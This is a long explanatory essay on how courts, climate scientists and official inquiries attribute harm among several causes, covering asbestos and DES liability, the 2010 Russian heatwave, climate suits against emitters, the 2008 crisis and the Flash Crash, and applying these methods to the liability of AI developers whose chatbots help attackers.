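Enid Costello worked from 1966 to 1984 at a factory whose owner, Greif, negligently exposed her to small amounts of asbestos. She died of mesothelioma in 2006. She had no other known exposure at work, but everyone breathes in some asbestos from the air. The trial judge estimated that this background exposure gave her a risk of 24 in a million and that the factory raised it to 28.39, an increase of 18%. He dismissed the claim because the factory had not doubled her risk.

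The UK Supreme Court held Greif liable. The attributable fraction was 1 − 24/28.39, or about 15%, so Greif would have owed about 15% of the damages under *Barker*. Under the 2006 Act it owed the full amount, and there was no other employer to share it.

Lord Phillips asked why shares of exposure, if they are accurate enough to divide damages, can't also be used to decide who caused the disease. An employer responsible for more than half of the exposure would then be liable under the ordinary rule, and the rest would not. He answered that an employer's share of the exposure need not equal the probability that it contributed to the disease, because scientists had abandoned the theory that a single fibre starts the disease, and earlier and later exposures might interact. He added that even if the two were equal, the exception to the ordinary rule would still be fair to a worker whom four negligent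 employers had each given a quarter of his exposure, since each could otherwise escape liability by pointing to the other three.

### Market share

American courts faced a harder version of the problem with DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage and that could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made it from the same formula, and by the time a daughter fell ill, often nobody knew whose product her mother had taken. The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), decided by the Supreme Court of California, relied on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters had negligently fired towards a third man and one of them had hit him in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury, and held both fully liable when neither could. Both hunters were defendants in *Summers*, but only five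 of the roughly 200 manufacturers were parties to the *Sindell* appeal.

The California judges therefore created a new rule. If the plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it can show it did not make the dose in question. One manufacturer had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after the plaintiff was born.

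Suppose 1,000 daughters each suffer $1 million of harm, and one company sold 10% of the drug. The company pays each daughter $100,000, or $100 million in all. It would have paid the same total if the 100 daughters its pills harmed had been able to prove it and recover in full. Market-share liability uses an attribution made for the whole group to compensate each member, so the court doesn't have to decide which company caused any single cancer. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company could have to pay even when it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

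The method depends on every manufacturer's product being the same. Lord Phillips discussed an example from another American case, in which a taxi knocks someone down in a town with three blue cabs and one yellow one, and nobody sees its colour. He pointed out that the chance that the cab was blue would depend much more on the cab companies' driving standards and accident records than on the number of cabs. Chatbots differ too, in how readily they help an attacker, so dividing liability by number of users would charge a careful developer the same rate per user as a careless one.

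### Several drugs in one death

The US Supreme Court took a much stricter approach in a criminal case, *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of such a drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say Banka would have lived without it. One said his death would have been much less likely.

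The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the ordinary meaning of "results from" requires a but-for cause. Justice Scalia gave an example from baseball. If a team wins 1–0, the victory results from its only home run, but if it wins 5–2, nobody would say the victory resulted from a home run in the first inning. The judgment did not clear Burrage of selling heroin, and the Court did not decide whether a death "results from" a drug that would have been enough to kill on its own. The Court was interpreting one criminal statute, under which prosecutors had to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, so its decision does not bind courts that award compensation.

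Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, proposed a test in the 1980s that handles overdetermination better. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that condition. This is close to Rothman and Greenland's model of component causes in epidemiology. Suppose five units of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and seven factories release one unit each. The fish would still have died without any one factory, so none is a but-for cause. But each factory's unit is a necessary part of a set of five units that is just enough to kill the fish, so the NESS test counts all seven factories as causes. Burrage's heroin would likewise be a cause if some combination of the drugs in Banka's body was deadly with it but not without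 it, even if the other drugs would have killed him anyway.

The NESS test defines what counts as a cause, but it would not have helped the workers in *Fairchild*, who lacked evidence of whose fibres had started their tumours. If A's fibres alone started a tumour, B's fibres were not part of any set of conditions that produced it, and the experts couldn't tell whether that had happened.

### When a later crime breaks the chain

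Even a proven cause may not be a proximate cause. Courts ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct and whether someone else's later act broke the causal chain. Traditionally, a free and deliberate act broke the chain, especially if it was a crime. The main exception is for defendants who had a duty to guard against that act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders escaped from a training camp on an island, allegedly while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable because the guards were there to prevent escapes by boat.

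A federal appeal court reached the opposite result in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998). Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had sued manufacturers of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the bomb, arguing that the companies should have made it harder to detonate. The court held that the bombers' crime was unforeseeable and broke the chain of causation.

An AI developer could resemble either the guards or the fertiliser companies. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, so they can hardly argue that nobody foresaw such requests. If a company's monitoring flagged an attacker's account and the company did nothing, it is in much the same position as the sleeping guards. It has a better case for calling the attack unforeseeable if the attacker got past sound safeguards with a trick that no expert had anticipated.

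A separate rule, which the California court considered in *Sindell*, makes a company liable for another's wrong if it knows of the wrong and gives "substantial assistance". It would rarely apply to AI developers, because they seldom know what a particular user is planning.

### Three companies and one attacker

Suppose an attacker disables a city's hospitals with malicious software, causing $100 million of damage, after getting partial help from models made by companies A, B and C. Suppose also that each company was negligent in failing to stop its model from helping, and that the attacker's crime does not break the chain of causation. The assumption of negligence is important because *Fairchild* and *Sindell* relaxed the proof of causation but still required proof that a defendant had done something wrong or sold a defective product.

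In one version of the facts, each model supplied a different part of the software, and the attacker could not have obtained any part elsewhere. All three companies are then but-for causes, which satisfies even the strict rule in *Burrage*. Each is liable for the full amount.

In another version, help from any two of the three models would have been enough. No company is a but-for cause, because the attack would still have succeeded if any one model had not helped. Under the NESS test all three companies are causes, because any two models form a sufficient set in which both are necessary. None is a cause under the rule in *Burrage*. The question that case left open, about causes that are sufficient on their own, does not apply because no model was enough by itself.

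The case closest to *Fairchild* is one where a single model supplied the decisive code but the records are gone. Suppose investigators estimate a 45% chance that the model was A's, a 35% chance that it was B's and a 20% chance that it was C's, and C has since gone bankrupt. For market-share liability, suppose A has 60% of the chatbot market, B 25%, C 5% and companies outside the lawsuit 10%.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Victims receive |
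|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional liability, as in *Barker* | $45 million | $35 million | $80 million |
| Joint and several liability, as in the 2006 Act | $56 million | $44 million | $100 million |
| Market share, as in *Sindell* | $60 million | $25 million | $85 million |

The but-for test fails because no company is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. The NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test also fails, because nobody can prove whose code was part of a set of conditions sufficient to cause it.

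The percentages would be hard to establish. Asbestos exposure can be roughly measured in years of work, but the number of messages an attacker sent to each chatbot would be a poor measure, since one answer can matter more than a thousand others. Investigators could give similar requests to the same versions of the models and compare how useful the answers were. This would show what each model could do, but not what it had told the attacker.

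An English court might also refuse to apply the exception. The three models probably count as causes of the same kind, but the attacker may also have used a search engine, a manual or a knowledgeable friend. If these other sources work through a different mechanism, the case looks more like *Wilsher*. When almost everyone uses AI, attackers will usually have used other sources too, so defendants will often be able to make this argument.

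### Whether to relax the but-for test

One reason to relax the test is deterrence. Lord Bingham pointed out in *Fairchild* that under the ordinary rule, an employer could become immune to mesothelioma claims by hiring only people who had already breathed in too much asbestos elsewhere. Under the same rule, each AI developer would be safer from a lawsuit the more chatbots an attacker consulted. The majority in *Sindell* argued that manufacturers are in the best position to discover and prevent defects, and can insure against the cost of injuries and spread it among their customers.

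The other part is fairness to victims, who are not to blame for the missing evidence. This argument may be stronger for AI than it was for DES. The drug companies had no records of who took their pills, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep records of conversations. If victims bear the burden of proof, the company benefits from deleting those records. A rule like the one in *Summers*, which makes each defendant prove that it didn't cause the harm, would give the company a reason to keep them. The rule would work badly for models that anyone can download, because the developer has no record of an attacker's conversations with them.

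However, relaxed rules of causation make some defendants pay for harm they did not cause, and full liability can make them pay for nearly all of it. Lord Hoffmann warned in *Barker* that liability would increasingly fall on companies that had a very small part in the exposure but happened to be solvent or insured. Similarly, a developer whose model adds a little risk to many kinds of disaster could become liable for all of them. Lord Brown accepted the result in *Sienkiewicz* only because he saw no logical place to stop after *Fairchild*. He concluded that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril", and that claimants with other diseases should expect little flexibility.

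Both sides' arguments are weaker against proportional liability. Suppose 100 attacks each cause $100 million of damage, and one negligent company's model was decisive in 15 of them, but nobody can tell which 15. The company caused $1.5 billion of harm. It would pay nothing under the but-for test, because the probability that its model was decisive in any given attack is only 15%. It could owe $10 billion under joint and several liability if no other defendant can contribute. It would pay $15 million per attack under proportional liability, or $1.5 billion in total, which gives it the right incentive to prevent the harm. But it would still pay for the 85 attacks in which its model was not decisive, and victims are still not fully compensated if other defendants are bankrupt.

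The incentive also weakens when all the harm comes at once. A company with $20 billion in assets cannot pay more than $20 billion, whether it owes $30 billion or $300 billion. Beyond that point, a larger judgment gives it no further reason to take care.

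## How climate science attributed the 2010 Russian heatwave

In July 2010 a high-pressure system settled over western Russia and kept cooler weather away for weeks. The month was more than 5°C hotter than the region's average July. *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey et al., 2012) cites estimates that 55,000 people died, the year's harvest fell by a quarter and the economy lost more than $15 billion. Russia had heatwaves long before human-caused global warming, so climate scientists wanted to know what that warming had added to this one.

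Their method, event attribution, has three steps:

1. Define the event, for example as an average July temperature above some threshold in a particular region.
2. Estimate its yearly probability in the present climate (P₁) and in a climate without human emissions (P₀).
3. Calculate the fraction of attributable risk (FAR), which is 1 − P₀/P₁.

This is the attributable fraction used in epidemiology, with a modelled P₀ in place of the death rate among unexposed people. One way to estimate P₀ is to run a climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how often the event occurs. Another is to fit a statistical distribution to measured temperatures, let it shift with the global average temperature, and calculate the event's probability at today's average and at an earlier one.

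### "Mainly natural" or 80% due to warming

Dole, Hoerling and colleagues concluded in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* (2011) that the heatwave was mainly natural. They found no significant trend in western Russia's July temperatures between 1880 and 2009. They then ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and compared the results with runs under average conditions for 1971–2000. The 2010 conditions made little difference on average, but some runs produced a similar heatwave by chance, which suggested that natural variability was enough to explain the real one.

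Later that year, Rahmstorf and Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without warming. They studied how often a month sets a new heat record, by any margin. In a stable climate, the last of 100 Julys has a 1% chance of being the hottest, because every July is equally likely to hold the record. In their simulations, warming made a record about five times as likely, which gives a FAR of 1 − 1/5, or 80%. They wrote that their results contradicted those of Dole and his colleagues.

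Otto and colleagues argued that both could be right, because one team had asked about the heatwave's magnitude and the other about its probability. They used a climate model that members of the public ran on their own computers, with 1,600 simulations of the 1960s and 1,200 of the 2000s. A heatwave as severe as that of 2010 occurred about once every 99 years in the 1960s and once every 33 years in the 2000s. The yearly probability rose from about 1% to 3%, so

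FAR = 1 − (1/99)/(1/33) = 1 − 33/99 = 2/3.

In the same simulations, a once-in-33-years July had become about 1°C hotter. The 2010 heatwave was more than 5°C above average, so warming accounted for less than a fifth of its magnitude but two-thirds of its probability. One degree can triple the risk because Julys that would have fallen just short of the threshold now exceed it, and these near misses are much more common than extremes.

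Otto and colleagues called their figures "illustrative only". They compared the 1960s with the 2000s rather than worlds with and without human emissions, and their model ran about 3°C too hot before they corrected it. The return times imply only about 36 simulated heatwaves in the runs for the 2000s and 16 in those for the 1960s. With so few, chance alone could put the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) anywhere between about 40% and 80%. Dole and colleagues acknowledged that their 50 runs were too few to assess changes in extremes. At a probability of 3%, 50 runs would contain only one or two such heatwaves.

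Otto and colleagues estimated from measured temperatures that such a heatwave would occur once in about 1,000 years in a stable climate and once in about 250 years with the warming trend. This gives a FAR of 75%, close to two-thirds, although the event is more than seven times rarer than in the simulations.

The reconciliation also works only if western Russia had warmed. If July temperatures had shown no trend, as Dole and his colleagues found, a shift in the average could explain neither the heatwave's magnitude nor its increased risk. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, a faulty correction for urban heat erased the warming from the Moscow data. But Dole and his colleagues had checked four data sets, and none showed warming since 1880. Otto and her colleagues looked only at the years after 1950, for which they considered the data more reliable, and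 found that the region had warmed nearly twice as fast as the globe. Part of the disagreement was therefore about which years to examine.

Otto and her colleagues also suggested describing the 80% instead as the share of the current risk that is due to warming. As with asbestos, reading it as the probability that warming caused this particular heatwave requires a further assumption, here that warming never prevents a heatwave that would otherwise have happened.

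### How the definition changes the answer

Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and warming moves the whole curve up by 1°C. The table shows the result for three thresholds. The last column is the share of the excess heat that comes from warming in a July that just reaches the threshold.

| Threshold, above the old average | P₀ | P₁ | FAR | Share of excess heat |
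|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 15.9% | 30.9% | 49% | 50% |
| 5°C | 0.62% | 2.28% | 73% | 20% |
| 7°C | 0.023% | 0.135% | 83% | 14% |

As the threshold rises, warming explains a larger share of the probability and a smaller share of the heat, even though the climate is the same in all three rows. Someone can therefore emphasise warming by choosing a high threshold and reporting the FAR, or play it down by reporting the magnitude of the same event.

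Estimates also depend on the region, dates and measure of heat used to define the event. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, examined the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. They averaged day and night temperatures over the dates and US states listed in a disaster database, which left out Canada. They estimated that warming since 1850–1900 had added 3.1°C and made the heatwave more than 10,000 times as likely, although the lower end of their range was only seven times. An earlier study, which defined the event differently, found that warming had added 2.0°C and made the heatwave at least 150 times as likely. Both studies found that warming had a strong influence, but a court that needed a specific figure would first have to choose a definition.

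Scientists usually choose to study an event because it happened, which can make it seem more extraordinary than it was. Otto and colleagues point out that the region they studied covers less than 1% of the world's land. If there are 100 regions of that size with independent weather, a once-in-250-years heatwave will strike one of them every two or three years on average.

### Taking the weather pattern as given

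Some climate scientists use storylines instead of estimating the probability of a rare event. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) describes these as narratives in which researchers take some conditions as given, often the movement of the air, and estimate what warming added. For the 2010 heatwave, a researcher would take the high-pressure system as given, simulate it in a cooler and a warmer climate, and compare the temperatures. The result applies to this heatwave rather than to heatwaves in general, which is closer to what a court wants to know.

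Critics object that this ignores any effect of warming on the weather pattern itself. Suppose warming triples the chance of extreme heat whenever such a system forms, but halves the number of systems. Extreme heat then becomes only 1.5 times as likely, so the FAR is 33%, whereas taking the system as given would put it at 67%. The effect could be real, since Dole and colleagues cite high-resolution models in which such systems become less frequent over Europe and the Atlantic later this century. A storyline can show that warming made this heatwave hotter even if it also made such heatwaves less common.

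### From warming to particular companies

Event attribution assigns part of a heatwave to human emissions as a whole, but a lawsuit needs a specific defendant. The physicist Myles Allen suggested in 2003 that if warming tripled the risk of a flood, emitters should be liable for two-thirds of the damage, in proportion to their contributions to the warming. Under this rule, with the illustrative FAR of two-thirds and losses of $15 billion from the 2010 heatwave, a company responsible for 1% of the warming would owe $100 million.

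Callahan and Mankin consider the FAR a poor guide to damages, because losses often depend on how hot a heatwave is and not on how likely it was. They instead remove one company's emissions from a simulation and estimate how much less damage there would have been:

1. A simple climate model calculates global temperature with and without the company's emissions.
2. Statistical relationships drawn from 80 simulations by larger models translate the difference into a change in each region's five hottest days of the year.
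3. An equation based on past economic data converts that change into lost income.

By this method, Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020, and for $1.98 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 (90% range $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion). Losses for all 111 companies in the study total $28 trillion.

The results for single heatwaves are much less certain than those for heatwaves as a class. The five largest emitters together made the hottest days of the 2010 Russian heatwave 0.27°C hotter. Chevron's estimated share of the losses is $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The economic equation describes an average response to heat, and Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that individual regions and years differ from it.

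The losses also depend on the year from which emissions are counted. An emitter responsible for 5% of the global total would account for $4.2 trillion in losses if counting starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus on climate change. The method covers only heat, so victims of Hurricane Helene's floods could not easily use it, as Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* notes. It also leaves out the benefits of fossil fuels and attributes emissions to the fuel's producers, even though their customers burned it. A court could equally assign the same tonne of carbon dioxide to a power station or a motorist, just as it could assign the harm from a chatbot's answer to the chatbot's developer, the company that deployed it or the user.

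Quilcaille and colleagues applied event attribution to 213 heatwaves and the emissions of 180 "carbon majors", large companies and state producers of fossil fuels and cement. The 180 account for 57% of human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 and about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity. Dividing the increase in probability was harder, because a company's effect depends on how much warming the others have already caused. The researchers calculated how much the probability falls when they remove one company's emissions from the present climate, and how much it rises when they add those emissions to a climate without any of the 180. They averaged the two results. This resembles the average attributable fraction, except that each company enters only first or last. For all but one heatwave, which they dropped from the analysis, the contributions added up to the total within the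 margin of error.

The most striking results can mislead. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 of the 213 heatwaves studied at least 10,000 times more likely, but made the 213 only 0.04°C hotter on average. The multiplier is so large because it divides the company's contribution by a pre-industrial probability close to zero. Suppose a heatwave's yearly chance was 1 in 10 million before industrialisation and is 2% today. Suppose also that removing one company's emissions would lower today's chance to 1.8%, while adding them to a world without the other companies' emissions would make almost no difference. The average of these two effects is 0.1 percentage points, which is 10,000 times the original chance. But without the company, the heatwave would still be 90% as likely as it is now.

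Quilcaille and colleagues conclude that the emissions of any one of the 180 companies, even the smallest, would have been enough to make possible some heatwaves that were otherwise virtually impossible. The multiplier doesn't establish this, because half of it comes from a calculation that leaves every other company's emissions in place. As Scientific American reported, the estimates are also very uncertain for many heatwaves, largely because the most extreme ones are so rare.

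### Lliuya v RWE

A German court considered the liability of a single emitter in a case that began in 2015. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, about 25 km from a glacial lake. He argued that melting ice had raised the risk of a flood and that RWE, a German energy company, should pay 0.38% of the cost of protection against it, the company's estimated share of industrial emissions. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts that share at roughly €17,000, implying a total cost of about €4.5 million.

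The Regional Court of Essen dismissed the claim in 2016, reasoning that RWE's emissions were not a but-for cause of the flood risk because the risk would exist without them. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this reasoning. According to Ashurst's *Greenwatch*, the court held that every increase in temperature, however small, makes glaciers melt faster and adds to the risk. The two courts applied the same test to different outcomes. Without RWE's emissions, there would still have been a risk, but it would have been smaller.

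RWE also argued that its 0.38% contribution was too small to matter. The Hamm court answered that the contribution should be compared with those of other emitters, and by that standard it was large. The court also held that a company in RWE's position could have foreseen the harm since the mid-1960s, and that government permits for its power stations did not protect it from liability.

Lliuya nevertheless lost in May 2025, because the court was not convinced that his house was in danger. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at 1%. According to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), they also expected the water to rise no higher than 20 cm, which would not damage the structure. Lliuya's own expert argued that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock and put the chance at 10% or even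 20%. The court replied that its experts had already allowed for climate change. Lliuya also proposed multiplying the 1% by a "climate factor" of two to four, but the court considered even the resulting figure too low to count as an imminent threat.

The claim would have failed even with better attribution science. If warming were responsible for the entire risk, a FAR of 100%, the chance of a flood would still have been 1%. The claim failed before the judges assessed the attribution evidence, as Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) notes. So although they accepted causation in principle, they didn't test whether anyone could prove how much RWE had added to the danger in Huaraz.

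The ruling does not bind other German courts. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, notes that higher courts in Munich and Stuttgart had dismissed climate claims because the defendants had broken no law. RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) warns that civil liability for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that no climate lawsuit anywhere had yet led to liability damages.

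### What climate science has and AI lacks

Event attribution relies on physical models, long records and a broadly agreed baseline. Analysts of AI don't have comparable versions of any of these, though they can partly make up for each gap.

No model can simulate a century of wars, pandemics and financial crises with and without AI. Analysts could instead link several smaller models, as Callahan and Mankin did. For an engineered epidemic, trials could estimate how much a chatbot improves someone's chance of completing steps towards making a pathogen, and models of disease spread could estimate how many more people die if the warning comes three weeks late. Neither would show how many people would attempt an attack. For that, forecasters rely on expert judgement, which isn't constrained by the laws of physics as climate models are.

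Incidents inside computer systems are easier to study. If a developer has kept the exact version of an AI agent and a copy of its surroundings, investigators can rerun the incident many times, then change a safeguard and run it again. They would still need enough runs, because if the agent causes harm in one run out of 1,000, there is a 95% chance that 50 runs will show no harm.

The lack of long records is harder to overcome. Even with temperature data since 1950, scientists have to extrapolate to estimate the likelihood of a once-in-250-years heatwave. Records of harm involving AI chatbots are much shorter, since ChatGPT, the first widely used one, was released in late 2022. Analysts could extrapolate from frequent harms such as fraud to rarer and larger ones. But Otto and colleagues extrapolated only after checking that the weather pattern of 2010 was a stronger version of the one behind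 ordinary hot Julys. An attack that shuts down a country's power grid may not be a larger version of ordinary fraud, in which case data on fraud would be of little use in estimating its likelihood. Incomplete reporting would also bias the results. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves in the database that Quilcaille and colleagues used were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, though these regions are also prone to extreme heat.

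A baseline is harder to define for AI than for the climate. Climate scientists commonly use the average climate of 1850–1900, and physics determines what happens when they remove greenhouse gases from a model. No equation predicts what people would do without AI. Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they study individual companies. Callahan and Mankin hold the global oil trade constant when they remove Chevron's emissions, although other producers might have sold some of that oil instead.

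Analysts could agree on a few baselines in advance, such as no AI or the AI available on a certain date, and publish a result for each. This would make studies comparable and stop anyone from choosing a baseline after seeing the results. Agreeing on a baseline would not make it more likely to match what would have happened otherwise.

Otto and her colleagues' distinction between probability and magnitude does not depend on a climate model, so it also applies to the invented epidemic at the start. Without AI, the chance of an attack would have been 0.5% instead of 1%, a FAR of 50%. The death toll would have been 1.3 million instead of 2.0 million, so AI accounts for 35% of the magnitude. Multiplying each probability by its death toll gives 20,000 expected deaths with AI and 6,500 without it, so AI's share of expected deaths is 67.5%. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing such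 attacks would need the 67.5% figure. An inquiry into why so many people died in an attack that had already happened would start from the 35% figure.

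## What official inquiries blamed for the 2008 financial crisis and the 2010 Flash Crash

An official inquiry usually has to explain a single event that nobody can rerun. The US Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find out what caused the 2008 financial crisis. The Commission reviewed millions of pages of documents and interviewed more than 700 witnesses, according to RTTNews. In January 2011 its ten members published three different explanations. The six Democratic appointees supported the majority report, and no Republican appointee did (R Street Institute, 2018). Three of the Republicans, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. The fourth, Wallison, blamed government housing policy in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement* (2011).

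All ten commissioners agreed on the outline. American lenders made huge numbers of risky mortgages while house prices were rising. Financial companies bundled many of these mortgages into securities, rating agencies declared the securities safe, and investors around the world bought them. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and the securities lost much of their value. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and lenders panicked.

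| Account | Essential causes | Compared with | Less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Failures by regulators, bank managers and rating agencies | The United States with regulators who used their powers | Low interest rates, government housing policy |
| Hennessey and colleagues | Ten, including a credit bubble, bad mortgages, heavy borrowing by banks and a panic | Europe, where banks also failed under different rules | Mortgage fraud, US interest rates |
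| Wallison | US government housing policy | The United States without that policy, and other housing bubbles | Deregulation, derivatives, poor risk management |

### Choosing among the causes of 2008

The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Its prime example was that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending but didn't. The majority also wrote that the credit bubble required low interest rates and easily available capital, which makes them but-for causes of the bubble. But it held that these conditions need not have led to a crisis, and named the failure to restrain lending as a principal cause. It seems to have chosen among the causes based on who had a duty to act.

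It treated computer models in the same way. Banks and rating agencies had let mathematical models replace judgement, and the models at Moody's, one of the agencies, were flawed. The majority thought the crisis could not have happened without the agencies. But it blamed the people who had relied on the models and rejected "computer models gone haywire" as an explanation. A commission investigating a crisis in which banks had relied on AI could likewise find that AI was a but-for cause and still name the bankers as the main cause.

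Hennessey and colleagues objected that the majority had listed nearly everything that went wrong. They narrowed the list by comparing the United States with Europe. Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and large banks failed in several European countries, some of which regulated banks more strictly than the United States did. The three dissenters argued that a cause found only in America, such as Wall Street's influence in Washington, could not explain the European bubbles and bank failures. They therefore gave more weight to causes that both regions shared, especially the large inflow of savings from China and the oil-producing countries. They classed mortgage fraud as a contributing factor because the crisis would probably have happened without it.

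Europe was an imperfect comparison group, however, because some of its banks had bought American mortgage securities and were therefore exposed to the cause that the comparison was meant to remove. The failure of a German bank that held such securities doesn't show that stricter American lending rules would have made no difference. The ten causes are also of different kinds. The last, that the financial crisis harmed the wider economy, describes part of the outcome.

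Wallison drew the opposite conclusion from foreign housing bubbles. He argued that some were larger than the American one but caused only small housing losses when they deflated. The United States differed, in his view, because half of its mortgages, about 27 million, were subprime or otherwise risky. He held that the government had caused this by pressing lenders to relax their standards, and that the crisis would never have occurred otherwise. The dissenters were partly explaining different outcomes, since Hennessey and his colleagues asked why banks failed on both sides of the Atlantic, while Wallison asked why a fall in house prices did so much more damage in America.

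They also disagreed about facts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes Wallison's view, points out that his argument depends on the count of 27 million loans, which came from his colleague Edward Pinto. Wallison complained that the Commission's staff never showed Pinto's research to the other commissioners. In *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), a conference presentation, he attributed 19.2 million of the loans to government agencies and programmes, and to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. That is 71% of the loans by number and 59% by value.

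Neither percentage measures the share of the losses. The majority found that loans held by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac defaulted much less often than loans that other companies had turned into securities, even when the borrowers were similar. If 10% of the government's 19.2 million loans and 30% of the other 7.8 million defaulted, for example, the government would account for 71% of the loans but only 45% of the defaults.

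Even agreement on the losses would not have settled what lenders would have done without government pressure. Wallison assumed they would have made far fewer risky loans. The majority thought that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had followed Wall Street into the market, in which case private lenders might have made many of the same loans anyway. The dispute was not purely partisan, since nine of the ten commissioners agreed that the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods, was not a significant cause.

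Hennessey told KUNC (2011) that the word "avoidable" was one of the few key differences between the majority and his group. He did not know whether anyone could have foreseen the crisis. The majority answered such doubts by listing warnings that officials had ignored, such as the explosion in risky lending. Both sides were asking what would have happened if regulators had acted differently. The answer depends on whether the imagined regulators know only what real ones knew in 2006 or also what everyone had learned by 2011.

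### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Investigators of the Flash Crash had much better data than those who studied the 2008 crisis. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1,000 points within minutes, without any news to explain the drop, and soon recovered nearly all of it. According to CNNMoney (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

The Flash Crash began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors use them to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. Most of the details below come from a joint report that staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released in September 2010. All times are Eastern.

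| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The market was already volatile, and buyers were becoming scarce. |
| From 2:32 | High-frequency traders, who use fast computers to buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who sold shares at the same time and so spread the pressure to the stock market. |
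| About 2:42 | E-mini prices began to plunge. They fell nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. |
| Just before 2:45:28 | High-frequency traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and E-mini prices soon began to recover. |
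| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had cost $39.98 three minutes earlier, traded at one cent. A minute later they were back at $39.51. |
| 3:08 | E-minis were close to their price before the plunge. |

Waddell & Reed's algorithm was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, its target for the next minute would be 900. If they then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, its target would rise to 2,700, although no new long-term buyer had arrived. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts.

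### Trigger, amplifier or background condition

An algorithm can trigger a crash at a particular moment, amplify the fall once it has begun, or be a background condition that leaves the market vulnerable beforehand. In any of these roles, it can be a but-for cause. However, removing a trigger might only postpone the crash, while removing a background condition might make the same trigger harmless.

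The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the official reports on the Flash Crash. For the first, in May, the SEC analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The September report treated a large sale by an algorithm as the trigger. The algorithm also amplified the crash because it sold faster as volume rose. High-frequency traders amplified it too when they sold what they had just bought. Market nervousness about European government debt was a background condition. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

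CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the emphasis on one customer. In a statement reproduced in Misunderstood Finance (2010), it noted that the customer's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. But volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands, so it is a poor measure of how much the market can absorb. A better measure is the number of contracts traders are willing to keep, which was far smaller.

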